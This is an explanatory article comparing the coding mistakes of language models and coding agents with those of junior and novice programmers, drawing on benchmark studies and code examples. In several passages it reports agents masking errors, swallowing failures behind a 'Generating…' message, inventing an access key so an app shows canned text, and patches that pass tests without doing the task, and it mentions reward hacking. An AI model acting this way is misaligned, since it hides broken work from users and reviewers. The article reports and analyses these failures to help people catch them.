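# Plausible but wrong: how the coding errors of language models differ from those of junior programmers

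## What is plausible-but-wrong code?

Plausible-but-wrong code is code that reads well and passes the available checks but does not do what someone asked for. Human programmers have always written some of it. Language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, write it too, and they produce so much fluent code that telling the wrong code from the correct code has become a practical problem for anyone who builds software.

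Code can only be wrong relative to a specification, the statement of what it should do. The specification is occasionally a long document, but more often it is a sentence or two in a request, plus much that the person asking had in mind and never wrote down. Nobody can run a program against an unwritten intention, so people first check whether the code compiles, runs and passes its tests. They then face the harder questions of whether it meets the specification and whether it will keep working as the system around it changes.

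### The ladder of checks

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a machine can execute. It rejects code with faulty grammar, such as a missing bracket, and, in many languages, code that mixes incompatible types of data. Languages differ in how much they check before a program starts. In *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark of model-written programs in several languages, many Python programs failed while running because of missing imports or misplaced variables, errors that a compiler would have reported in the other languages.

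Running the code exposes instructions that are grammatical but impossible to carry out, such as reading the eleventh item in a list of ten, because the program stops with an error message. The best-known failing of language models is an error of this kind. A model sometimes calls a function, or a whole library, that does not exist. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, argued that people worry too much about this. The interpreter, the program that executes Python and similar languages, reports the invented name on the first run, and the programmer or the model can use the message to fix it. Willison considers the real risk to be mistakes that no compiler or interpreter reports. That seems right, although an invented name in a branch of the code that seldom runs can go undetected until that branch runs.

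A silent failure is wrong behaviour that neither raises an error message nor stops the program. The same mistake can cause an obvious failure in one language and a silent one in another. When a calculation in the *PROBE* programs produced a number too large for its integer type, Rust programs crashed, whereas C, C++ and Java programs typically continue with an incorrect value. Python integers have no fixed size limit.

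Programmers write tests to catch silent failures. A test is a short program that runs the code on chosen inputs and compares each result with an expected one, so it exposes an error only if one of its inputs triggers it. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The task involved handing a database password to another program through an environment variable, which has to be text. Django's developers converted the password to text first. Twenty-five patches (sets of changes to existing code) from AI systems left out the conversion. All 25 passed because the only password in the test was "secret", which is already text. A password stored as a number would have broken them.

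A patch can also pass its tests without doing what the request meant. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, describe a case from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Users who created a point with automatic evaluation off got an error about imaginary coordinates, even when the coordinates were ordinary whole numbers. The developers corrected the faulty check. An AI tool instead skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the error but also let through points that did have imaginary coordinates. The benchmark's tests didn't include such a point, so the patch passed.

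Static analysis tools, which inspect code without running it and warn about suspicious patterns, can find some of what tests miss. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) describe a model repairing code that built a system command from outside input, which lets an attacker insert their own commands. The model's patch added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. It passed because the tests used only harmless inputs, but the static analyser then flagged the call. Such warnings don't prove that a bug exists, so Bai and colleagues had to review the flagged patches by hand.

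Some code gets past all of this and fails years later because its surroundings have changed. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes a binary search that Joshua Bloch wrote for Java's standard library. Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly looking at the middle and discarding half. Bloch's version found the middle by adding the lowest and highest positions and dividing by two. If the sum exceeds 2³¹ − 1, the largest value a Java integer can hold, it turns negative and the search crashes. That takes a list of about a billion items, which was inconceivable in the 1980s, when a well-known textbook printed the same mistake alongside a proof that the program was correct. The mistake was in Java's library for about nine years before it broke someone's program. A fault that is already in the code but has not yet caused a noticed failure is called a latent defect. A regression,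 by contrast, is something that worked until a change broke it.

### One function in two languages

The same integer limit supplies a very small example of what a language model can get subtly wrong. It comes from Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, a post that the security company published in December 2025. Its author gave three models, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, this function in the language C and asked for a translation into Python:

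```c
int increment(int n) {
    return n + 1;
}
```

All three models gave the same answer:

```python
def increment(n: int) -> int:
    return n + 1
```

The first line of each version declares a function that takes an integer and returns one. In C, an `int` has a fixed size, 32 bits on nearly all current machines, so its largest value is 2,147,483,647. In Python, an `int` can be any size. The next line adds one and returns the result, and it is the same in both languages apart from C's semicolon. The two functions return the same result for 5 or −12. Given 2,147,483,647, the Python function returns 2,147,483,648, which is too large for a 32-bit `int` in C.

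In C, the compiler determines what happens instead, because the language standard leaves the result undefined. According to the secure-coding rules of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University, a compiler may let the value wrap round to the other end of the range, make the program halt, or assume that overflow never happens and optimise accordingly. GNU's *Basics of Integer Overflow* warns that some C programs rely on wrapping anyway and can misbehave once the compiler optimises them.

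The Python is not as clearly wrong as the post suggests. By the C standard alone, it is not wrong at all. Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, applies the usual rule that where the C is undefined, any result is consistent with it. If the inputs never come near the limit, the translation is fine. But if another part of the program relied on the number wrapping round to −2,147,483,648 (not to zero, as the post says, which is what unsigned integers do), the Python version breaks that part without any error message. Whether the translation is right therefore depends on what the original programmer intended, which the code does not record, and none of the three models raised the issue. The Python would run, pass any ordinary test and trigger no warnings from a static analyser, because nothing is wrong with it as Python.

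Hassnain re-tested eleven published systems that use language models to translate C into Rust, and counted a difference only where the C had a defined result. All eleven had released defective translations. Of the 160 defects, 93 were wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. For example, one C function computes *n*(2*n* − 1), but its Rust translation computes *n*². They agree at 0 and 1, but at 3 the C returns 15 and the Rust returns 9. The translation system's records still mark the function as passed. Across the eleven systems, the systems' own checks accepted 86 defective translations. For 81 of these, the check, as released, never compared the two programs on an input that exposes the defect. Newer models still produce defective translations. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (2026) reports that one of the translations by OpenAI's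 gpt-6-sol fails to preserve the original's behaviour on large inputs.

### Plausible patches and correct patches

Before language models wrote much code, "plausible" was already a technical term in automatic program repair, the research on software that fixes bugs without a programmer. The tools of the early 2010s generated many changes to a faulty program, ran its tests on each and kept whatever passed. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, called a patch plausible if it produces correct outputs for every input in the test suite, and correct only if it also removes the defect. They then re-examined the reported successes of three such tools.

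| Tool | Defects reported as fixed | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |

GenProg had produced 414 patches, often several for one defect. Of these, 110 were plausible and 5 were correct. Much of the drop from 414 to 110 came from bad test scripts. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program had ended normally, without checking the image. For the programming language PHP, the tests ran on the same copy of PHP that the patch had altered, so a bad patch could affect its own test results.

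The drop from 110 to 5 has a different cause. All but six of GenProg's plausible patches amounted to deleting functionality. If a feature's only test fails, removing the feature makes the failure disappear. One libtiff patch "fixed" a faulty check for integer overflow by removing it, which reopened a security hole that could let an attacker run their own code. Better tests did not help GenProg. After Qi and colleagues repaired the scripts and went through two rounds of adding tests that exposed the bad patches and rerunning the tool, it produced no patches. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018), a later check of repair tools, judged 11 of 84 test-passing patches correct.

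These counts come from older tools and don't measure how often today's models are wrong. The distinction still applies, but the failures look different. A patch that deletes a safety check is easy to spot for anyone who reads it with the program in mind. Model-written code, as Willison describes it, usually has "good variable names, convincing comments, clear type annotations and a logical structure", so wrong code can look plausible to a reader as well as pass the tests.

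### Coding agents, pull requests and hidden tests

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and tests, and decides when the work is done. Because it runs its own code, it can fix crashes and invented names before anyone else reviews the code. The mistakes that remain are therefore more likely to be silent.

An agent commonly submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change to a shared codebase that someone reviews before it is merged. A reviewer who accepts wrong code gives a false approval. In the Trail of Bits post, a reviewer recounts coming fairly close to giving one. A user of Vendetect, the company's tool for detecting copied code, hit a crash and asked Claude for help. Claude blamed a complicated function and submitted a long pull request that rewrote it. The reviewer, who had written the original function, found the diagnosis believable. The rewrite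 did stop the crash, but the tool's output was now empty and the tests failed. The crash was actually caused by two files in the user's project whose names differed only in a capital letter, which macOS ignores by default.

To measure agents, researchers rely on hidden tests, which the programmer, human or model, never sees. This makes it harder to write code that fits only the tests. It also guards against reward hacking, where a model scores well on the training measure without doing the intended task. An agent's own tests are a weaker guard because, as Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, a model that has misread the request may build the same misreading into the test.

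Hidden tests also miss errors. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. To pass, a patch must fix the tests that failed before the repair without breaking those that already passed. But the benchmark runs only the test files that the human developers changed in their own fix. When Wang and colleagues ran each project's full test suite on patches from three AI tools, 7.8% of the patches that had passed the benchmark failed. Yu and colleagues wrote stronger tests and ran them on 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents, and 2,184 of the patches, just under a fifth, failed. The two figures come from different patches and tests, so they do not show a trend.

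Tests can also fail correct code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, are faulty. Some of its hidden tests fail correct work because they check for details the task never mentioned, while others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. Projects may also reject code for reasons unrelated to correctness. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of three projects would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing pull requests from 2024 and 2025 agents, even after adjusting for how often they rejected human patches. Some of those rejections were for broken functionality and others only for style.

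### The comparison with a junior developer

Trail of Bits advises programmers to treat a model's output like the work of a junior developer who is new to the codebase. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has likened the models' errors to those of a hasty junior. A junior developer is a programmer in the first years of paid work, not a beginner (a student still learning to program). The comparison is appealing because software teams already know how to catch and correct a junior's errors. If the comparison holds, they can review and mentor a model in much the same way.

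People also write plausible-but-wrong code, so finding it in a model's output doesn't by itself show that models err differently from junior programmers. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which novices' patches also passed the visible tests and failed others, and Bloch, who made such an error, was an expert. Models may resemble junior developers in how many errors they make, what kind they make or how soon someone finds them, and differ in the other respects. For example, a model might make fewer but stranger errors than a junior developer, or make the same errors but have them found much later.

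## What mistakes do language models make in code?

Early language models often wrote programs that would not start or that stopped with an error message. Most mistakes by coding agents in 2026 are in programs that run. Some of the early mistakes looked strange to human programmers, and several of the less noticeable ones are still common.

### Ten patterns from early models

Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024), in *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, sorted 333 faulty Python functions by hand. The functions came from Codex, the OpenAI model behind the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and two open models, CodeGen and PanGu-Coder. Each model received the opening line of a function from a real project and the developers' short description of it, and had to write the rest without running anything. Two researchers labelled the functions independently and agreed on 78% of them,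 and a third helped settle the rest. A function could get more than one label, so the table gives shares of labels rather than of functions.

| Pattern | What goes wrong | All three models | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | The code does something other than what the description asks | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Missing corner case | The code works except on some unusual inputs | 15.3% | 23.5% |
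| Silly mistake | For example, both branches of a condition do the same thing | 9.6% | 7.8% |
| Hallucinated object | The code uses a function or variable that does not exist | 9.6% | 10.5% |
| Incomplete generation | The function is empty or breaks off partway | 9.6% | 9.8% |
| Wrong attribute | The code asks an object for something it does not have | 8.6% | 8.5% |
| Non-prompted consideration | The code adds a step that nobody requested | 8.2% | 11.8% |
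| Prompt-biased code | The code fits only the example in the request | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| Syntax error | The code breaks the grammar of the language | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Wrong input type | The code passes the wrong type of data to a real function | 5.9% | 2.6% |

Codex was the strongest of the three models. Compared with the other two, a smaller share of its mistakes were syntax errors, and a larger share were missed corner cases and unrequested steps, which usually don't stop a program from running.

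Codex also supplied a typical invented function. The task was to turn a list of file paths into search patterns, and this line was the whole answer:

```python
return [find_path_to_glob(x) for x in find_paths]
```

Tambon and colleagues noticed that when a model struggled with a task, it sometimes called a helper function that would have done the job but had never been defined. The function's name was made from words in the request, as in `find_path_to_glob`. Wrong attributes are a similar but smaller mistake. An attribute is a value or function that belongs to an object. PanGu-Coder, working with an object that reads command-line options, used an attribute called `flags` that such objects do not have. Python reports either mistake when it reaches the line.

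Prompt-biased code is less predictable. One request asked for a function that takes the corners of a polygon and returns each corner together with its two neighbours. The description used a polygon with four corners, ABCD, as its example. Codex wrote out the answer for four corners (with `vertices` shortened to `v`):

```python
return [(v[-1], v[0], v[1]), (v[0], v[1], v[2]),
        (v[1], v[2], v[3]), (v[2], v[3], v[0])]
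```

For a triangle, `v[3]` does not exist, so the program stops. For a pentagon, ABCDE, it returns four groups instead of five, and gives D the neighbours C and A instead of C and E. The same code can therefore fail with an error message or silently, depending on the input.

Tambon and colleagues' opening example is silent throughout. Codex had to return the option flags of a command-line program as one string, separated by spaces. Its function ended like this:

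```python
return " ".join(sorted(flags))
```

The call to `sorted` puts the flags in alphabetical order. Nobody had asked for that, and it made the output wrong. A human developer would rarely add such a step, according to Tambon and colleagues. In the model's defence, the description does not mention order at all, so the code breaks an expectation that nobody wrote down. But an earlier line in the same function has a plainer fault:

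```python
flags += parser_flags(subparser)
```

If the program has subcommands, the function calls itself to collect their flags. That call returns a string, and adding a string to a Python list adds its characters one at a time. A flag such as `--force` becomes two hyphens and five letters, which the sort then scatters through the output, and there is still no error message.

Tambon and colleagues write that human developers rarely call undefined functions or use attributes that do not exist. They also consider the models' bug patterns in general different from human bugs, except for misinterpretations and missed corner cases. Only this looser claim covers prompt-biased code. They labelled no human code, so their evidence is a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers plus their own judgement. They also note that code editors flag many of these errors as people type. A person may well type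 a wrong attribute and fix it seconds later. The models had no editor, so some of the difference may come from the tools.

### Errors that stop the program

Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, examined far more programs. All 86,726 failed to compile or crashed, and most came from the PROBE benchmark. The seven models, mostly small or old, wrote solutions to programming-contest problems in C, C++, Java and Rust. They had no tools, although some got further attempts after feedback. The researchers left out programs that ran but gave a wrong answer, because classifying those means working out what each program should have done.

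About 61% of the programs did not compile. In C++, more than half of the compilation errors were missing imports, the lines that make a library available to the program. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, wrote this:

```cpp
#include <iostream>
#include <bitset>
int main() {
    uint32_t a, b;
}
```

Code that uses the type `uint32_t` also needs the line `#include <cstdint>` at the top. In Java and Rust, the most common compilation error was combining incompatible data types. The most common cause of crashes in C, C++ and Java was reading outside the bounds of a list.

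These are simple mistakes, and the newest model in the study, OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120b, rarely made the most common one. It left out only one import across all its C++ programs, while Gemini 2.0 Flash left out 532. GPT-oss-120b had 102 C++ compilation errors in total, and the other six models each had between 347 and 2,486.

The models often fixed a visible error but left the program wrong. After feedback, they removed about 80% of the missing-import errors, but only 12% of the affected programs then passed all their tests. The programming language also affects which mistakes are visible, as it does with integer overflow. Wrong assumptions about the input format caused about a quarter of the crashes in Java but only about 1% in C. Nogueira and colleagues explain that the usual input functions in C skip spaces and blank lines, so the same mistake can produce a wrong value instead of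 a crash.

*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025, since updated) covers 126 studies up to June 2026. It compares OpenAI's models from GPT-2 to GPT-4o and concludes that low-level bugs decrease as models get stronger, while errors of logic and meaning become more prominent. The survey advises caution, because researchers have studied some models much more than others and so found more kinds of bug in them. The comparison also ends with GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Logic errors could also become more prominent without becoming more numerous, because if a model stops omitting imports, they make up a larger share of the remaining bugs.

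### What agents get wrong

Evidence on newer agents is similar. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) describes teams of agents that built applications from scratch, including an instant messaging service. The applications earned partial credit on 86% of the checks they failed. The teams nearly always delivered something that ran but was incomplete. Missing features, incomplete logic and unhandled edge cases accounted for 56% of the failed checks.

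The most detailed breakdown is in an appendix to *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026). BOBA gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, sequences of requests on real Python projects and ran hidden tests after each request. The appendix categorizes the 4,787 requests that failed. The last column of the table covers only the first failure in each sequence.

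| Cause | All failures | First failures |
|---|---|---|
| The agent broke behaviour that the request did not touch | 28% | 44% |
| The agent left part of the specification undone | 14% | 11% |
| The new code had the wrong logic | 11% | 11% |
| The new code was correct but the tested path never reached it | 7% | 5% |
| Suspected fault in the benchmark | 33% | 24% |
| Other, or no cause assigned | 7% | 5% |

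The percentages are rough because GPT-5.6 assigned the labels, and in an earlier round two models chose the same label only 55% of the time. A second model then re-ran the 1,733 cases that looked like benchmark faults or had no label. It confirmed 795 as problems with the tests and attributed 743 to agent errors. In the revised count, regressions rise to 31%, missed requirements to 18%, and "unverified assumptions", which were rare in the first count, to 19%. Regressions are the most common agent error in both counts.

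An invented example shows how easily a regression happens. Suppose a program stores user names in lower case, and someone asks for a lookup that ignores capital letters:

```python
# before
def find_user(name):
    return users.get(name)

# after
def find_user(name):
    return users[name.lower()]
```

The new version finds "Maria" as well as "maria", as requested. But the old one returned an empty result (`None`) for an unknown name, while the new one raises an error. Any part of the program that relied on the empty result is now broken, and a test of the new feature would still pass.

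When the agents in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment broke something, it was usually their own earlier work. In 1,111 of the 1,251 cases where a regression made an existing test fail, the test belonged to an earlier request in the same sequence. Each request opened a new conversation, so the agent had no memory of the earlier ones. In one case GPT-5.6 had to change some decorators so that users could stack several on one function. Decorators are labels placed above Python functions to add behaviour. GPT-5.6 searched the project's history for earlier behaviour to preserve, found that the decorators were "only just added in the latest commit", concluded that there was nothing to preserve and redesigned them. That commit was its own answer to the previous request, and after the redesign, two of that request's tests failed.

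Regressions probably rank so high because every request in a sequence adds something that the next one can break. The ranking differs for other kinds of work. *CrossSWE* (2026) tested agents on changes that span several codebases, and the most common failure was a mismatch between the codebases, such as incompatible interfaces, which accounted for 41% of Claude's failures and 44% of GPT's. Unfinished work accounted for 29% of Claude's failures.

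*BC-Bench* (2026) also found unfinished work, using bug-fixing tasks in a specialised language for business software. GitHub Copilot, running Claude Opus 4.6, failed 176 of 505 attempts. In 78 of those, it changed the right part of the code but got the fix wrong. Researchers labelled 36 of the 78 as incomplete and 34 as errors in business logic, the rules and calculations the software exists to carry out. Only eight misused the language or its libraries.

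An incomplete fix can look very thorough. One of Tambon and colleagues' examples, again from Codex, is a function that should check whether a given address refers to the computer that the program is running on:

```python
return host in ['localhost', '127.0.0.1', '::1']
```

The list contains `localhost`, the usual name for "this computer", and its IPv4 and IPv6 addresses. It omits the computer's own network name, which the developers' version looks up. Most people testing the function would try `localhost` first and see it work.

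Wrong logic means that the code is finished but calculates the wrong thing. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), agents had to write a program that checks, among other things, whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For an equilateral triangle, the two circles are the same. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 2, but the circle through all three has a radius of 2.5. If the limit is 2.2, the program wrongly answers that the points do not fit. The researchers found the fault with a million random test cases.

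Sometimes the logic is right but in the wrong place. Cuadron and Gupta describe agents that added new behaviour to a neighbour of the function in the request. An invented example might look like this:

```python
def export_csv(rows): ...     # the request names this function
def export_table(rows): ...   # the agent adds the new option here
```

Anyone who reads `export_table` sees a working feature, and anyone who calls `export_csv` gets the old behaviour.

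The remaining cause that Cuadron and Gupta identify is the agents' reliance on their own tests. It has no row in the table because it accompanies the other causes. The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but they tested what they had written, which was not always what the request had asked for. When their own tests had passed, 8.3% of submissions still failed the request's hidden tests, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. These cases made up 59% of the submissions that failed the hidden tests.

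### Applications that hide their own errors

Benchmarks like these score code with tests or fixed checks. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, instead used five coding tools to build more than 15 applications from descriptions of what it wanted, and recorded everything that went wrong. In January 2026 it sorted the hundreds of failures into nine patterns. Its tests ended in November 2025, when two of the tools ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it doesn't report what share of the failures fit each pattern, so the list is more useful for identifying possible failures than for estimating how common they are.

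Some of the error patterns are visible on the screen. An agent asked for a calendar grid listed the days in a single column. In a to-do list, dragging one task below another left the items in the wrong order because the agent's code updated only part of the stored list. Other patterns are inside the program, such as confusing two kinds of database identifier, exposing private data, or editing the wrong component as the project grows. An agent may also write nearly the same function twice, which may cause no failure until someone changes one copy and forgets the other.

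DAPLab's example of faulty business logic is a shop that gives 10% off orders over $40. In simplified Python:

```python
# what the shop wanted
total = sum(prices)
if total > 40:
    total = total * 0.9

# what the agent wrote
total = sum(p * 0.9 if p > 40 else p for p in prices)
```

The agent's version applies the discount to each item that costs more than $40. Both versions charge $45 for a single $50 item. For two $30 items, the customer should pay $54, but the agent's version charges $60. Both prices look reasonable, so someone would have to know the rule and do the sum to notice the error.

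The pattern that matters most for silent failures is error handling. In a journal application, a button asks a language model to summarise the day's entry. When the request failed, the agent's code did roughly this:

```javascript
setStatus("Generating…");
try {
  showSummary(await generateSummary(entry));
} catch (error) {
  console.error(error);
}
```

The `catch` block intercepts the error and writes it to the developer console, which ordinary users never open, while the screen keeps showing "Generating…". In another version of the feature, the agent had used a made-up access key instead of asking for a real one, so every request failed and the application displayed a stock sentence, "Today was a good day…", in place of the summary. The circle and discount errors are silent because nothing in the code detects a problem, whereas the journal application did detect one but the agent's code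 hid it from the user.

DAPLab observes that coding agents repeatedly suppress errors to keep an application running. This fits its examples better than its broader conclusion that traditional bugs are visible and those of coding agents are silent. That conclusion is too simple, because human programmers also write silent bugs and agents' programs still crash.

### Silent security failures

Security mistakes are especially easy to miss because the program still does everything its users want. Bai and colleagues ran seven agent frameworks (software that organises a model's work into steps and roles) 1,030 times and found 170 cases in which the code passed the available functional checks but had a security weakness. All seven frameworks used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the proportions may not hold for current agents. The researchers also chose tasks to cover many kinds of failure,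 so 170 in 1,030 is not an estimate of how often agents fail.

They divide the failures into three classes. In omissions, which make up 48% of the cases, the agent left out a protection the task required. In about half of these, as in the earlier example, it kept a dangerous function from the original code.

In another 21% of the cases, which Bai and colleagues call inadequacy, the agent added a protection that did not work. One agent tried to keep users inside a permitted folder by comparing text. A simplified version:

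```python
if path.startswith("/srv/files/"):
    return open(path).read()
```

The path `/srv/files/../../etc/passwd` passes this check, but each `..` means "go up one folder", so the path leads out of the permitted folder to a system file that lists user accounts. This class scored highest on the researchers' estimate of how exploitable the code was, although the estimate came from matching patterns in the code and not from real attacks. A reviewer who sees such a check may also assume that someone has dealt with the problem.

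The remaining 31% are introductions, where the repair created a new weakness. Frameworks that divide the work among several agents produced a larger share of these, some of them in extra files such as configuration and build scripts. In ten cases the agent wrote a password or signing key directly into the code, where anyone who can read the code can copy it. Bai and colleagues note that the login code around the key was often correct, which makes the mistake easy to overlook.

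## How do these mistakes differ from those of beginners and junior developers?

Many of these mistakes resemble those of junior developers. In January 2026, Karpathy wrote that models now made "subtle conceptual errors" like those of a "slightly sloppy, hasty junior dev", rather than basic syntax errors. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* also reports his complaints that models build on wrong assumptions without checking them, don't ask for clarification, and write 1,000 lines of code that they can cut to 100 when asked. In *There is no skill in AI coding*, the blogger atmoio rewrote these complaints as if they were about an imaginary employee, and nearly all of them still made sense.

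In a more flattering version of the comparison, which had been around for a year, the model is a superb junior who knows the syntax and libraries by heart but writes solutions that are too complicated and subtly defective. With either kind of junior, a reviewer can spend hours improving a draft before questioning the assumption behind it.

In mid-2026, the Linux kernel developer Jarkko Sakkinen rejected the comparison between coding agents and junior engineers, writing of never having met a junior who makes mistakes, masks bugs and takes easy shortcuts at the rate that agents do. Juniors, in Sakkinen's experience, prefer to show off the most elegant solution they can find. One person replied that they had only ever met juniors unlike those Sakkinen described. Another remembered being on vacation when juniors put in a hack to get something done, knowing it was a shortcut and expecting trouble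 for it.

Karpathy describes the kind of error and Sakkinen mainly the rate, so both could be partly right. But they disagree about whether juniors hide bugs. DAPLab observed agents repeatedly suppressing errors, which fits Sakkinen's view of agents, but it did not observe any juniors.

Even people who find the comparison useful make exceptions. In *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, the engineer Addy Osmani repeats the line about the hasty junior but later writes that AI makes mistakes "a competent junior wouldn't". Dan Luu writes in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* that an agent will do things that would get a person fired immediately. Agents can also be much better than juniors. *Agents Aren't Juniors, They Are Amnesiac Spies*, on avdi.codes, describes an agent that was told to use the Table Data Gateway pattern, a standard way of organising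 database code, and did it perfectly the first time. A junior would have needed a lot of help but, unlike the agent, would have learned from it.

Early users of GitHub Copilot noticed that knowing where human errors tend to be can mislead programmers when a model wrote the code. One developer spent a long time hunting for a bug because Copilot had suggested a field called `accessTokenSecret` when the real name was `accessSecret`. Copilot's version looked like something from the documentation, whereas a person's wrong field name is often a recognizable typo.

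None of these people counted errors. Researchers have counted beginners' errors, though, on a very large scale.

### What beginners get wrong

Altadmri and Brown (2015), in *37 Million Compilations*, analysed a year of work by about 265,000 users of BlueJ, a Java editor for beginners. A data collection project saved the code each time a user compiled it, and nearly half of the 37 million compilations failed. Altadmri and Brown searched the code for 18 kinds of mistake and found about 2.4 million instances. They based the 18 kinds on a list that other researchers had made by asking teachers what their students got wrong. The table gives the six most common kinds and two rarer ones that the compiler does not report.

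| Mistake | Example | Share | Median time to fix | Compiler error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched brackets or quotation marks | `while (a == 0]` | 33.1% | 17 seconds | Yes |
| Wrong arguments in a method call | `list.get("abc")` | 19.4% | 58 seconds | Yes |
| Missing return statement | One path through a method returns nothing | 14.3% | 37 seconds | Yes |
| Assignment instead of comparison | `if (a = b)` | 7.3% | 111 seconds | Yes |
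| Ignored return value | `myObject.toString();` | 5.1% | 1,000 seconds or more | No |
| Strings compared with `==` | `if (a == "start")` | 5.1% | 1,000 seconds or more | No |
| Semicolon after a condition | `if (a == b);` | 2.1% | 401 seconds | No |
| `&` instead of `&&` | `if ((a == 0) & (b == 0))` | 1.2% | 1,000 seconds or more | No |

Mistakes with brackets, arguments and return statements make up two-thirds of the total, and students usually fixed them within a minute. Mistakes that produce no error message lasted much longer. For three of those four kinds, more than half the instances took at least 1,000 seconds to disappear or never did. Some needed no fixing, since ignoring a return value is often harmless and `&` usually gives the same result as `&&`.

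Comparing strings with `==` is a real fault, and often a silent one. In Java, `==` checks whether two variables refer to the same string in memory, not whether the text matches:

```java
String a = "start";
a == "start"                      // true

String b = scanner.nextLine();    // the user types: start
b == "start"                      // false
```

The first comparison succeeds only because Java keeps only one copy of identical strings written in the source code. A student who tests the program with such strings sees it work, but it fails when a user types the same word.

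The percentages are shares of the 18 kinds of mistake on the list, not of all student mistakes. The list omits programs that calculate the wrong thing and students misreading the exercise, so the data cannot show how common those errors are.

Students' syntax errors peak slightly at the start of the academic year, while their type and semantic errors peak later. Altadmri and Brown attribute this to the order in which courses introduce topics. In their survey, Gao and colleagues describe a similar shift from older to newer language models, presumably for other reasons.

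### One false belief, many errors

Students repeat some mistakes much more than others. Those who put the condition of an `if` in curly brackets generally did it once, while those who called a method with the wrong arguments did it about seven times on average. Students repeated bracket errors nearly as often, but Altadmri and Brown consider those easy to make by accident. Repeated errors with arguments and return statements, however, probably mean that the student hasn't understood types or the order in which a program runs.

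A false belief about how a programming language works is called a misconception. Yeltekin (2026), in *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, tests for one with a short Python program much like this:

```python
scores = []
if len(scores) > 0 and scores[0] == 100:
    print("full marks")
else:
    print("no full marks")
```

Python evaluates the left side of `and` first and stops if it is false. Here the list is empty, so Python never reads its first item, and the program prints "no full marks". A student who believes that Python always evaluates both sides expects an error.

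The same belief can cause trouble in code that looks quite different. An invented example:

```python
backed_up = save_to_disk() and save_to_cloud()
```

The student expects this line to save two copies every time. But if saving to disk fails and returns `False`, Python skips the cloud copy, so neither copy is saved. The student may also write two nested `if` statements where one condition with `and` would do, to avoid an error that couldn't happen. A teacher who has worked out what the student believes can predict both habits and correct them with one explanation.

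Students' errors in general are harder to predict. Brown and Altadmri (2017), in *Novice Java Programming Mistakes*, compared educators' estimates of how common various mistakes are with the BlueJ data. The estimates matched neither the data nor one another.

It is less clear that models' errors come in families like this. Yeltekin took 30 Python misconceptions from a published catalogue, had Claude Fable 5 write two questions about each, and gave the 60 questions to 13 models. All six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, answered every question correctly. The two weakest models, both small and open, each got ten wrong. Large models don't seem to share these misconceptions, although predicting what a short program prints is much easier than writing a long program correctly.

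Misconceptions about the programming language also don't explain the silent errors that DAPLab and others found in agents' code. The shop's discount code uses Python correctly to implement a rule that the shop didn't ask for.

The patterns in models' errors seem to depend more on the request than on the programming language. Codex made up function names from words in the description, and wrote polygon code that worked only for the polygon in the example. Different models and agents also make the same error on the same task, as with the missing text conversion in the Django patches and the wrong circle that many agents calculated. This gives reviewers reason to be wary of requests that contain only one example, or that leave out a requirement because it seemed too obvious to mention.

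That is a weaker kind of prediction than the teacher's. To find out whether a model has anything like a misconception, researchers would have to give it many ordinary tasks and check whether an error in one predicts related errors in others.

### Bugs that models write on request

Several researchers have compared models' bugs with students' bugs directly, but they asked the models to write bugs on purpose. Their results measure how well a model can imitate a student, not which errors it makes when asked for correct code.

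In *Synthetic Students*, MacNeil, Rogalska and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to add bugs to five Java programs. When GPT-4 was given no further guidance, 68.8% of its 125 answers had bugs outside Altadmri and Brown's 18 kinds. More than half of these were logic errors, such as counting 0 and 1 as prime numbers, or loops that started or stopped one step off. Students make such errors too, but Altadmri and Brown had not looked for them, so GPT-4's bugs were more like students' than the 68.8% suggests.

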